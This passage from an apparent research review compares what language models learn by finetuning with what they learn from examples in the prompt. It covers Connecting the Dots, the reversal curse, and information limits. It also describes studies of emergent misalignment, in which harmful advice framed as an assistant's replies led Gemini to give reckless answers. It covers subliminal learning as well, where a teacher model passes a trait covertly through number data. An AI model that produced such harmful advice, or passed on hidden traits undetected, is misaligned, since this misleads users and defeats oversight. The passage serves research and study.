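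Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight pieces of dangerous advice about either risky investments or extreme sports in the prompt of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one version of the prompt, the advice appeared as an assistant's replies to users, followed by a new question for the model to answer. In the other, the same wording appeared in documents for the model to consult. The researchers asked 64 questions, most of them unrelated to the advice. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

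Over ten separate sets of examples, presenting the advice as an assistant's replies raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. With the same text presented as documents, the rate stayed below 1%. For a question about isolation after moving abroad, Gemini recommended that the user cut off their social support and adapt by "sink-or-swim" after seeing the reckless replies. After seeing the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and finding a community.

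The gap persisted when Liu and colleagues removed every question related to finance, physical risk, medical safety, illegality or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35 questions, 28.6% of answers were misaligned when the prompt contained the finance replies, and 1.1% when it contained the finance documents. People who rated a sample of 320 responses without knowing which prompt had produced them found the same difference.

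The researchers then varied how the prompt presented the finance advice.

| Presentation of the same eight pieces of advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 68.0% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| A log of an assistant's replies, with the same instruction | 52.3% |

When Liu and colleagues kept the instruction to continue but replaced the harmful advice with safe advice of the same length, they got no misaligned answers. They acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain this pattern, because a model that follows an instruction to imitate harmful advice will give harmful advice. That explanation is weaker for the first experiment, where the prompt contained no such instruction.

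A researcher who had tested only the documents could have concluded that Gemini couldn't pick up a general tendency from eight examples. The same caution applies to Locations, though the opposite format may work best there. Treutlein and colleagues presented the distances as earlier exchanges between a user and an assistant, which encourages the model to keep answering with distances and directions. They then asked a different kind of question, which required the model to treat those answers as evidence about a city. A prompt that presented the distances as records to consult might have worked better.

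More examples also did not help Gemini pick up the tendency. The gap for finance was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts because the model refused more often. A score that falls as examples are added can therefore reflect more refusals. Nobody has shown what caused the decline on Mixture of Functions.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect in xAI's Grok 4.1 than in Gemini, and a weaker one in Kimi K2.5 that appeared only when the examples stated false beliefs. They found none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent. These results are weak evidence that the models failed to infer the hidden fact, because a model could recognise what the examples have in common and still decline to act on it. A model would have no such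 reason to decline if the hidden fact were about a distance or a coin flip.

Prompting and finetuning can also produce similar behaviour in different ways. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) finetuned open models on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Before finetuning, they measured how far each model's activations for each of 822 test questions were from its average activations for the training questions. After finetuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before finetuning.

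Prompts that elicited an evil persona showed no such relationship with distance. Li and colleagues conclude that finetuning does not simply switch the model to an evil character. The persona prompts don't directly test learning from examples, so the result doesn't show how a few-shot prompt would compare. But given this result, it is risky to assume that a model's response to a prompt reveals what finetuning has done to it.

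Format affects finetuning too. Li and colleagues found that training data written as requests for advice produced significantly more misalignment than the same content written as code. The Python format in *Connecting the Dots* may therefore have contributed to the difference between prompting and finetuning, since it had improved performance.

### Is it harder to use recalled examples?

The second premise seems reasonable because a model that recalls examples needs an extra step before it can combine them. The ImplicitHop tests by Detkov and colleagues, in which models did much better on two-hop questions when the facts were in the prompt, support it.

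However, Treutlein and colleagues compared two different models. They put the examples in the prompt of GPT-3.5 before finetuning, but the model that might have recalled examples was GPT-3.5 after finetuning. The argument works only if finetuning didn't improve the model's ability to infer latents from examples. If it did, the original model could fail with the examples in its prompt while the finetuned model succeeds by recalling them and inferring the latent.

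In Mixture of Functions, finetuning directly trained such an ability. The model learned to predict all three outputs in each document, and for the second and third, it could work out which rule was in use from the pairs above. The finetuned models learned to identify the rule almost perfectly. This is still inference from examples in the prompt, though it is easier than identifying an unfamiliar rule because the models only had to choose between two rules they had seen many times.

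*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how finetuning can create an ability to infer. The right continuation of the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," is "Greece". To produce it, the model has to infer from the examples that the hidden attribute is the country rather than, say, the architectural style, and then recall the Parthenon's country from its weights. The paper calls this contextual recall.

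The researchers trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial version of this task, with 256 subjects and eight types of attribute for each. In the training sequences, filler words came between a subject and its attribute, and each type of attribute had its own statistical pattern of filler, much as "is located in" signals a place. The transformer learned to recall the facts when the prompt included the filler. When the researchers removed the filler and gave the transformer only example pairs, its accuracy was close to zero.

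Vasudeva and colleagues then finetuned the transformer on sequences of example pairs for half of the subjects. Afterwards it could also answer questions about the other half, whose attributes it had learned only during the original training. The test prompts had no filler words between subject and attribute. Finetuning still worked when its sequences kept one to five of them, too few to identify the type reliably. The researchers conclude that finetuning gave the transformer a new way to work out which fact to retrieve, rather than teaching it new facts.

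They explain how this could work with a simplified transformer that has a single layer and several attention heads, each of which selects information from a different part of the input. One head adds a point to every attribute of the right type. Another subtracts a point from every attribute that doesn't belong to the subject in the question. For the Parthenon's country, the scores would be:

| Candidate answer | Head that selects the type | Head that selects the subject | Total |
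|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Doric (the Parthenon's style) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roman (the Colosseum's style) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Only Greece has the right type and belongs to the right subject. Before finetuning, the first head gets the type from a word that names it, and a list of pairs contains no such word. Finetuning changes this head so that it gets the type from the attributes in the examples, such as "Canada" and "Italy", but leaves the facts stored in the second head unchanged. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one or two gradient steps on each of the relevant matrices are enough for perfect accuracy on all subjects. One assumption is that the finetuning data include every attribute value at least once.

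With more examples in the prompt, the finetuned two-layer transformer became more accurate and its activations for prompts about the same attribute type became more alike, until both levelled off. When the researchers moved these activations towards the average for a different type, the answer shifted to that type. This suggests that the transformer had combined the examples into a representation of the hidden attribute type.

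Failure before finetuning therefore does not reliably predict what a model can do afterwards. But the study by Vasudeva and colleagues does not show that finetuning on distances taught GPT-3.5 to infer cities. They trained their transformer on sequences that rewarded the inference they later tested. It inferred the attribute type from examples in the prompt and recalled only one fact from its weights. To infer a city at answer time, GPT-3.5 would have to recall many facts from its weights and combine them.

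Training can also determine whether additional examples help. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small GPT-2 models from scratch to fit curves from points in the prompt. Both learned multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. Each also trained on a fifth kind of function, which was weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x for one model and multiples of sin 3x for the other. The researchers then tested both on sums that neither had seen.

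The difference was large for sums of all four basic functions. The table shows the average squared error, which would be 0.359 for random guessing.

| Points in the prompt | Model that had trained on one kind of sum | Model that had trained on no sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.031 | 0.218 |
| 11 to 20 | 0.0041 | 0.206 |
| 21 to 30 | 0.0012 | 0.207 |
| 31 to 40 | 0.0007 | 0.184 |

The model that had never trained on sums barely improved with more points in the prompt, while the other model's error fell by a factor of more than 40. Training on one kind of sum had taught the second model to infer others. The exception was sin x plus cos x, which both models fitted well. For products, training on more kinds of combinations generally reduced the error further. With up to ten points in the prompt, the average error on products was 0.032 for a model trained on no combinations, 0.025 after training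 on one kind, 0.018 after two and 0.013 after four.

These results fit the flat scores in *Connecting the Dots*. Treutlein and colleagues saw little or no improvement between 10 and 200 examples, and inferred that the poor performance wasn't due to having too few examples. If a model lacks the relevant ability, its scores can stay flat however many examples it receives. But scores that are flat up to 200 examples don't rule out improvement beyond that, and Agarwal and colleagues had already extended prompting to hundreds or thousands of examples in 2024.

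Finetuning undermines the second premise to an extent that depends on what each task rewarded. In Functions, many documents required the model to combine two functions, and in Mixture of Functions, the model could infer a rule from earlier pairs. The prompted model beat the baseline on both tasks, so neither premise is secure for either task. In Parity Learning, each document reported a single sum, but finetuning taught the model arithmetic it could not do before.

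In Locations and Coins, each document contained only one observation about a hidden city or coin, so no document directly trained the model to combine observations. Finetuning could still have improved this ability as a side effect, but neither the contextual-recall study nor the curve-fitting study gives a reason to expect that. The argument from in-context failure is therefore strongest for these two tasks. It adds most in Locations, because Coins already has more direct evidence for training-time inference. However, the in-context evidence for Locations comes from one prompt format and mainly from GPT-3.5.

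## Do many training documents hold information that no context window could?

GPT-3.5 may have failed with examples in its prompt because 200 documents held too little information. "Too little" can mean several things. The documents might not fit in the context window. They might fit, but the model can't infer the latent from them in one forward pass. Or they might fit but not reveal the latent to a reader, because the connection between the documents and the latent exists only in a particular model's weights.

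### How much text the documents contain

*Connecting the Dots* gives no token counts, but its sample documents allow a rough estimate. The question about Santiago and its answer take about 20 tokens, plus several to mark who is speaking. Questions about direction are longer, so 35 tokens is a reasonable average for a Locations document. These estimates leave out the standing instructions, which a prompt needs only once.

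| Task | Tokens per document | Evidence about one latent | Whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 35 | 180,000 | 880,000 |
| Functions | 40 | 200,000 | 3.8 million |
| Mixture of Functions | 60 | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| Coins | 45 | 70,000 | 270,000 |
| Parity Learning | 70 | 2.2 million | 2.2 million |

OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists a context window of 16,385 tokens. That fits about 470 Locations documents, or 9% of the 5,045 documents for one city. Parity documents are longer, so 200 of them would have nearly filled the window.

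Current windows are more than 60 times larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input, and Anthropic lists one million for several Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. All the evidence about one city, function or coin now fits, as do the complete datasets for Coins and Mixture of Functions. The complete Locations dataset would just fit in GPT-6 Astra's window, though the estimate could easily be off by enough that it wouldn't. At OpenAI's listed prices, a prompt of that size would cost about $18 per question without caching. OpenAI does not offer finetuning for GPT-6 Astra, so outside researchers can give it the data in a prompt but can't finetune it on the same data for comparison.

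Most of this text is repetition. Apart from the extra phrasings, the documents about City 50337 contain about 500 distances and 500 directions. A table with one line per known city would take about 5,000 tokens, which would have fit in GPT-3.5's window in 2024. If each phrasing had its own random error, the table could list the average. The inputs and outputs of one function would take even less space, since there are only 198 possible inputs. The 32,000 parity documents contain at most 246 different sums, because two copies of a variable cancel out.

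The 1,500 flips of one coin reduce to two counts, such as 1,200 heads and 300 tails. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient, because the individual flips add no evidence about the coin's bias. The documents for these tasks therefore exceeded GPT-3.5's window only because of how the researchers wrote them, though shortening them requires knowing what to count.

### How many examples each latent needs

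Treutlein and colleagues calculated the minimum number of examples only for the coins. The other minimums below are separate calculations from their task descriptions, and all of them assume a reader who makes no mistakes.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8, and both are equally likely beforehand. The reader sees n flips, counts the heads H, and answers 0.7 if H is below some threshold τ and 0.8 otherwise. The error rate is

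error = ½ P(H ≥ τ | 0.7) + ½ P(H < τ | 0.8)

Treutlein and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest error for each n. The error first drops below 10% at 122 flips and below 5% at 200.

A normal approximation shows where these numbers come from. The expected number of heads is 0.7n for one coin and 0.8n for the other, a gap of 0.1n. The standard deviations are √(0.21n) and √(0.16n). For an error rate of 10%, the threshold must lie 1.28 standard deviations from both expected counts, so

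0.1n = 1.28 × (√(0.21n) + √(0.16n))

which gives n ≈ 121. Replacing 1.28 with 1.645, the value for 5%, gives about 199. So many flips are necessary because each provides only about 0.01 bits of information about which coin it is. Saying which side a coin favours is much easier. For a coin with a bias of 0.7, nine flips are enough for 90% accuracy.

Whether the 200-shot prompts held enough evidence depends on how the researchers chose the flips, and they report only that they filtered the examples for relevance. If all 200 came from the coin in question and kept the original proportions of heads and tails, an ideal reader could tell 0.7 from 0.8 with 95% accuracy. With 50 flips from each of the four coins, the accuracy would be about 80%. Sampling evenly from the distinct documents would have removed the evidence, because every coin has as many distinct heads documents as tails documents.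 That seems unlikely, but the uncertainty about how the flips were chosen makes the in-context result for Coins harder to interpret than the others.

Parity Learning has eight unknown variables, each either 0 or 1, so there are 256 possible assignments. Each document can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so determining all eight variables takes at least eight documents, none of which follows from the others. Twenty random documents include eight such documents more than 99% of the time. To solve for the variables, the reader combines sums so that terms cancel. For example, if A + B + C + D is odd and A + B + C + E is even, then D + E must be odd. A computer can solve for all the variables instantly, but a model that has to answer immediately would need to work through a long series of steps that depend on one another.

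Two points determine a linear function. If f(2) = 8 and f(5) = 17, the output rises by 9 when the input rises by 3, so the function is 3x + 2. Some of the 19 functions are not linear. The hardest two to tell apart are x and max(x, −2), the larger of x and −2, which give the same output for 101 of the 198 inputs. Ten random examples still distinguish them about 99.9% of the time.

A single distance narrows the hidden city's location to a band about 500 kilometres wide, which covers at most 4% of the Earth's surface. Three distances usually narrow it to one region a few hundred kilometres across, which may still include both Paris and London, about 344 kilometres apart. If the known cities lie evenly in all directions, their distances to Paris and to London differ by 219 kilometres on average. The random error spreads each distance over a range of 400 kilometres. If the hidden city is Paris,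 each distance therefore rules out London about 55% of the time (219/400). After five distances, London remains possible in about 2% of cases.

A real model has imperfect knowledge of geography, and more examples can compensate for this and for errors in the data. But a 200-shot prompt would still be enough if about half of its documents gave distances. Even if the model's own estimates were off by 300 kilometres on average, with independent errors for different cities, a statistical fit to 100 distances would locate the city to within about 60 kilometres.

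Two hundred relevant examples therefore held enough information, in principle, for all five tasks, provided the coin flips kept their proportions. Apart from that doubt about Coins, GPT-3.5 failed because of limits on what it could compute from its prompt, including how it interpreted the question, rather than because information was missing. This supports how Treutlein and colleagues use the in-context results, although a model that fails with one prompt format might succeed with another.

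### Finetuning cannot add information about the latent

A standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the comparison more general. Write I(X; Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let z be the latent, D the training dataset, W₀ the starting weights and W the weights after finetuning. Finetuning computes W from D, W₀ and random choices, such as the order of the documents, that provide no information about z. Then

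I(z; W) ≤ I(z; D, W₀)

In words, the finetuned weights hold no more information about the latent than the dataset and the starting weights do together. The proof is short. Someone who already has D and W₀ learns nothing further about z from W, so

I(z; D, W₀, W) = I(z; D, W₀)

and W alone can't be more informative than all three together.

The formula includes the starting weights, W₀, because the distances in D, the Locations dataset, reveal little without the knowledge of geography in W₀. A model with the whole dataset in its prompt has both, so it has at least as much information about City 50337 as the finetuned model. A model with only part of the dataset in its prompt could have less, which is why the minimum numbers of examples matter.

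The inequality doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. Finetuning can likewise turn information that is hard to use into a form that a single forward pass can use. In Locations, it could do this over hundreds of gradient updates, each building on the ones before, which allows many more sequential steps than one forward pass.

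### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a preference from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. A teacher model with a trait, such as a preference for cats, generates data on an unrelated subject, and a student model trains on that data.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction) saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, keep 10,000 examples, and finetune the student on them without the system prompt. The student can then become more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

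Cloud and colleagues also tried to find the trait in the teacher's output. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud's team asked other language models to judge the data, and also put examples in a prompt for in-context learning. Neither method could detect or identify the trait. In the city task, by contrast, anyone with a map could work out the answer from the documents.

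The student's starting weights seem to supply the information missing from the numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model (cited in Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Owls*). Hadley and Gultepe suggest that an instruction about cats shifts a model's choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights. A student with the same connections can follow them in reverse, from the numbers to the preference. When the researchers added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. Noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on meaningful associations.

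This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the information about the trait lies in the numbers and the starting weights together. If the prompted model is a copy of the student before finetuning, it has both and can still fail to identify the trait. Using the weights in a forward pass doesn't let the model compute how a gradient update on the numbers would change them.

### The theorem on one gradient step

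Cloud and colleagues gave a short proof that a student imitating its teacher can't move away from the teacher's trait if the gradient step is small enough.

Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's training change them by a small amount Δ_T. On an unrelated input x, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. The student starts with the original output and takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's. Apart from the learning rate, its weights change by

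Δ_S = JᵀJΔ_T

The overlap between the two changes is then

Δ_T · Δ_S = |JΔ_T|²

which is a square and can't be negative. If the teacher reached its weights by one gradient step on a loss that measures the trait, Δ_T points in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. To a first approximation, the student's step therefore lowers the loss too, or leaves it unchanged.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's change is (1, 2). On some unrelated input, the output responds to the weights at rates of 3 and −1, so the teacher's output changes by 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. The student's update is (3, −1), which looks quite unlike (1, 2), but their overlap is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, which is positive. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, and its output would differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait. The overlap would no longer be a square,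 so it could be negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through a similar one-step case and also relies on the shared starting weights.

Real finetuning takes many steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first update and does not guarantee that later updates keep pointing the same way. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with small networks that classify handwritten digits and have three extra outputs with no assigned meaning, besides the ten for the digits. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing.

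The student's gradient overlapped positively with the gradient for recognising digits on 78% of the steps, but the average cosine similarity was only about 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small overlap at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. The student had learned to recognise digits from many small updates in a consistent direction, without any labelled images.

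The gradients of language models contain a similar signal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* compared numbers from a cat-loving teacher model with ordinary numbers.

The 2026 paper reports that a gradient step on the teacher's numbers pushes the student's activations slightly further towards the teacher's steering vector for cats than a step on ordinary numbers does. Hadley and Gultepe found the same kind of correlation when they used a steering vector to give the teacher its preference. The model's activations while it read the numbers showed no such correlation. In these experiments, the trait was detectable in how the numbers would change the weights, but not in how the model processed them.

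### How far subliminal learning depends on the setup

Later work has weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a starting model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the initial weights, the order and content of the pretraining data, and the size and architecture of small open models. They counted the teacher's preference as transferred when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

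| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All three rates were well above chance, so a shared start is not strictly necessary, but the effect is far stronger with one.

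Some of the signal is also simpler than the early results suggested. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's replies, then generated new sequences by sampling numbers at those frequencies. These sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Someone who had the teacher's ordinary output to compare could notice the unusual frequencies, but the frequencies alone don't identify the animal the teacher favors, such as an elephant or a cat.

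The effect can also depend on the system prompt and the finetuning method. Nief and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for wolves by finetuning it with Qwen's default system prompt. With that prompt, the model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers at one LoRA setting, compared with 8.9% before finetuning. Without the prompt, it named them in 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, but Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer with full finetuning in a small Pythia model.

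Even a fragile effect counts against answer-time inference as a general account. A finetuned student that recalled every number sequence perfectly would have the same examples as a prompted model, which could not identify the trait from them. The preference must therefore come from the gradient updates. This shows that finetuning can succeed where prompting fails for a reason that has little to do with combining clues. The documents in Locations do describe the city, so this result does not settle what happened there.

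### Latents that would not fit in a window

A latent with many independent parts could be too large for a prompt. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned a Qwen model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with 420 randomly chosen parameters. The model needed 50,000 examples, at about 45 tokens each, to explain 92% of the variation in the outputs. That is roughly 2.3 million tokens, more than twice the size of current context windows. Each example gives four outputs, so determining 420 unknown parameters takes at least 105 examples, and rounding raises that minimum. The model therefore needed most of the 50,000 examples because of how it learns. A network with a million parameters would need at least 250,000 examples, or about 11 million tokens in the same format, even if the learner used all the information in each example.

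A latent can also be simple but have only a slight effect on each document. Suppose a word makes up 0.100% of all words if one hypothesis is true and 0.101% if another is. By the same approximation as for the coins, telling the two apart with 90% accuracy takes about 66 million words. A single count would summarise all those words, but only for a reader who knew in advance which word to count. Pretraining can pick up many such regularities at once, because each gradient update adjusts the weights without anyone choosing what to measure. Language models now pretrain on trillions of tokens, so a million-token prompt can easily be too short to reveal a regularity spread over the whole corpus.

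Treutlein and colleagues considered a different case, in which a developer deletes every explicit statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leaves hints across many documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. If only a few dozen documents contained the hints, those documents would fit in a prompt once someone had found them. During pretraining, the model would have to connect the hints among a vast number of irrelevant documents. The researchers expect this to make the inference harder than in their finetuning experiments, although they think the greater variety of pretraining data could also help.

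## Do finetuning and in-context learning generalise differently?

Finetuned models did better than prompted ones on all five tasks in *Connecting the Dots*, where no document stated the fact being tested. In other experiments, researchers stated invented facts outright, then asked models about simple consequences. Prompted models usually do better on these questions, sometimes by a very wide margin. Together, these results suggest that a finetuned model can locate a city from noisy distances but can't make a one-step deduction from a sentence it has memorised.

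### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of this kind concerns word order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. Some gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each order had 30 facts, and each fact was phrased 30 ways. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be stated in either order.

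| Order in the finetuning data | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These scores are for the largest GPT-3 model. The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

The model might have learned the reversed fact too weakly to state it. To check, the researchers compared the probability the model gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the finetuning data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs across four model sizes. A small GPT-3 model finetuned on more data, with 100 phrasings of each fact and 40,000 documents, still scored 0% on reversed questions. But when the prompt contained the sentence stating the fact, along with three worked examples of reversal, models of all four sizes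 reversed at least 96% of the facts.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the gradient update is "myopic", meaning that it depends on predicting the description from the name, not on whether the model will later have to predict the name from the description. The simplest example is a model that is only a table, with a separate score for each answer to each prompt. As in the coin calculation, each training document changes scores in proportion to the gap between the actual answer and the model's prediction, but it changes only the scores for its own prompt. Training on "Daphne Barrington" followed by her film therefore doesn't change the scores for a prompt about the film. If all names started with equal scores for that prompt, they stay equal.

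*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that training a simplified model only on the forward relation does not teach it the reverse. This is despite the fact that a transformer uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update could in principle affect both directions. The correct answer to a reversed question gets a margin of exactly zero over the wrong ones, as it did with the single matrix in the analysis by Huang and colleagues.

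The known remedies for the reversal curse mostly train the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. The training objective matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which has a different objective from Llama, reached about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. The same experiments indicate that the models understood inverse relations, so the order of the training text caused the reversal failures.

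Even a model that can recall a fact in both directions may store each direction separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares training methods that overcome the reversal curse and finds that they work only if training makes the model predict the entity that answers the reversed question. The models' internal representations looked more like two separate entries than one shared fact. On the first view, then, a model that has stored "City 50337 is Paris" won't necessarily be able to say which code stands for Paris.

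### The same facts in the prompt and in the finetuning data

Berglund and colleagues put one fact at a time in the prompt but finetuned models on many facts together. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used the same data for both methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either finetuned a model, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a dataset or put that dataset in its prompt.

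| Dataset | Training text | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 3,600 sentences from the reversal-curse data | Name the person described |
| Comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in 10 documents | Decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp |
| Syllogisms | 69 documents, each with two linked statements | Relate the two things that neither statement connects |
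| Hierarchy | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects | Rephrase, reverse or combine facts |

The hierarchy came from real relations, such as dogs being mammals and mammals being warm-blooded, but the researchers replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words so that Gemini could not answer from its earlier training. For the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents overlapped and the model handled longer prompts less well. So the prompted model never had more text than the finetuned one. An answer counted as correct if Gemini gave it a higher probability than the alternatives.

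On the celebrity questions, the prompted model scored near the maximum, while the finetuned model scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. The finetuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce during finetuning, whatever the description, so its low score reflects this preference as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

Prompting had a smaller advantage on the invented comparisons. The nonsense words may be the reason, since the prompted model's score on the celebrity data also fell sharply when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.

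On syllogisms, the finetuned model did better than chance but much worse than the prompted one. Lampinen and colleagues think some syllogisms follow familiar word patterns. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model might predict "All X include Z" by association, but the same association gives wrong answers when "all" becomes "some". Each pair of statements also appeared in the same document, the condition under which Balesni and colleagues found that models could sometimes combine two invented facts.

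On the hierarchy, the finetuned model answered some reversed questions at above-chance rates, an exception to the reversal curse, though prompting still did better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" has no practice in going from eagles to birds, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, that fact starts from eagles and suggests that they are birds. If so, several training documents together supported a conclusion in an untrained direction, which is closer to what Locations requires than reversing an isolated sentence is.

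Neither method did well when the only fact the training data gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to. The advantage of prompting also depended on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, it disappeared on some tests, including syllogisms, where finetuning did better. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models.

### Adding the model's inferences to the training data

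Since Gemini could draw these conclusions from its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write them out and added the text to the finetuning data. In one method, the model rephrased and reversed each sentence separately. In another, it received the whole training set along with one document and wrote down what followed from combining that document with the rest.

Finetuning on the enlarged data nearly matched prompting on the celebrity reversals and often exceeded it on the hierarchy. The second method generally did slightly better on the hierarchy. When a document contained several phrasings of a fact, the model learned more if each sentence became a separate training example. A likely reason is that within one example, the first phrasing makes the second easy to predict, leaving little error to correct, so the gradient update has little effect.

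Like finetuning itself, training a model on conclusions it wrote with the evidence in its prompt adds no information but makes the existing information easier to use. It also changes where the inference happens, because the model draws the conclusion while writing and finetuning only has to store it. The conclusion is no longer hidden, because a training document states it. Success after this kind of training is therefore not evidence that gradient updates can infer anything.

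### Why a learned function might run backwards

At first sight, the reversal curse should have stopped the models in *Connecting the Dots* from finding an input that produces a chosen output.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines a valid reversal of a training fact ARB, in which A stands in relation R to B, as asking for A given B and the inverse relation R⁻¹. Suppose f subtracts 1 and a document shows that f(77) = 76, so A is 77, R is f and B is 76. The reversed question is which input gives 76, but it is still stated in terms of f rather than f⁻¹.

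If finetuning taught the model that f means "subtract 1", the model can invert f by recalling the rule from its name, which is the direction it practised, and then undoing the subtraction, which it already knew how to do. If it had learned only separate input-output pairs, it would have to reverse a newly learned association to get from 76 back to 77, much as GPT-3 had to get from a film back to its director. Inverting f is therefore some evidence that the model stored a rule, but it is not conclusive, because a model might recall several pairs in the forward direction and estimate the input from them.

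This explanation is a conjecture, though it fits Berglund and colleagues' account of the gradient update. Questions that give the rule and ask for the function's name are harder to explain this way. The models in *Connecting the Dots* could also pick the right name when given its value. But if a question lists the possible names, a model can start from each one and compare the results, again without reversing anything.

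### Generalising by rule or by example

An earlier study, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), suggests that transformers might use their weights and their prompts differently. The study used a classification puzzle with two features. In a version with colours and shapes, the model is shown three kinds of object and has to classify a fourth.

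| Object | Label |
|---|---|
| Red circle | dax |
| Red square | dax |
| Blue square | wug |
| Blue circle | ? |

Colour alone explains the labels, so a model that generalises by rule labels the blue circle "wug". A model that generalises by example compares the circle with the objects it has seen. The circle has the same shape as a dax and the same colour as a wug, so this model gives each label half the time.

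Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch on number vectors with the same structure. The transformers followed the rule completely when they had learned the labels during training. When the labelled examples were in the prompt instead, they split their answers evenly between the two labels, as expected if they were comparing new items with the examples.

This would explain much of the conflict. Functions, disguised cities and coin biases are each a compact rule behind many examples, a kind of pattern that suits learning in weights. A prompted model can reverse a stated fact just by finding the sentence that mentions the film and copying the name from it. It can find that sentence from its similarity to the question alone.

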